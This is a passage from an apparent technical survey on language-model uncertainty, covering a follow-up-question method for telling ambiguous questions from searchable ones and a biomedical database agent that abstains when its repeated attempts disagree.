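One method has the model write a follow-up question before it chooses a remedy. If the follow-up only restates the original question, the model should reason further. Otherwise, the system gives the model a made-up answer to the follow-up and asks it for a different one. If the model can easily think of another answer, such as "London" instead of "New York" for "Which city are you referring to?", only the user can settle the matter. If the model repeats the made-up answer, the follow-up probably concerns a fact that a search could find. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy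 at identifying the cause of the uncertainty from 49% to 61%, so many cases would still get the wrong remedy.

The signals from earlier sections could help with this choice. A rare subject suggests that a search would help, while adapters that are all unsure in the same way may point to ambiguity or a problem beyond the model's ability. But none of these signals reliably identifies the cause. For example, a question can be both ambiguous and about a rare subject.

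### Agents that decide when to stop

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions using tools, can also use uncertainty to decide whether to deliver its work. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that queries biomedical databases and summarizes what it finds. The agent attempts each task five times, then the system computes two scores. The first measures how much the choice of tables varies between attempts. A table used in all five attempts adds no uncertainty, while one used in two of the five adds nearly the maximum. The second combines the summaries' perplexity with how well the summaries agree in meaning.

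If the sum of the scores exceeds a threshold, the agent abstains. Otherwise, it delivers the summary with the lowest perplexity. This procedure raised the share of correct claims from 82% to 94% on a public cancer database and from 84% to 90% on a private one. Each test set had only 20 tasks, and some of the improvement may come from choosing the best of five summaries rather than from abstaining. The variation between summaries resembles ensemble disagreement, but it comes from repeated runs of one model, so the agent can still deliver a false claim if it makes the same claim in every run.
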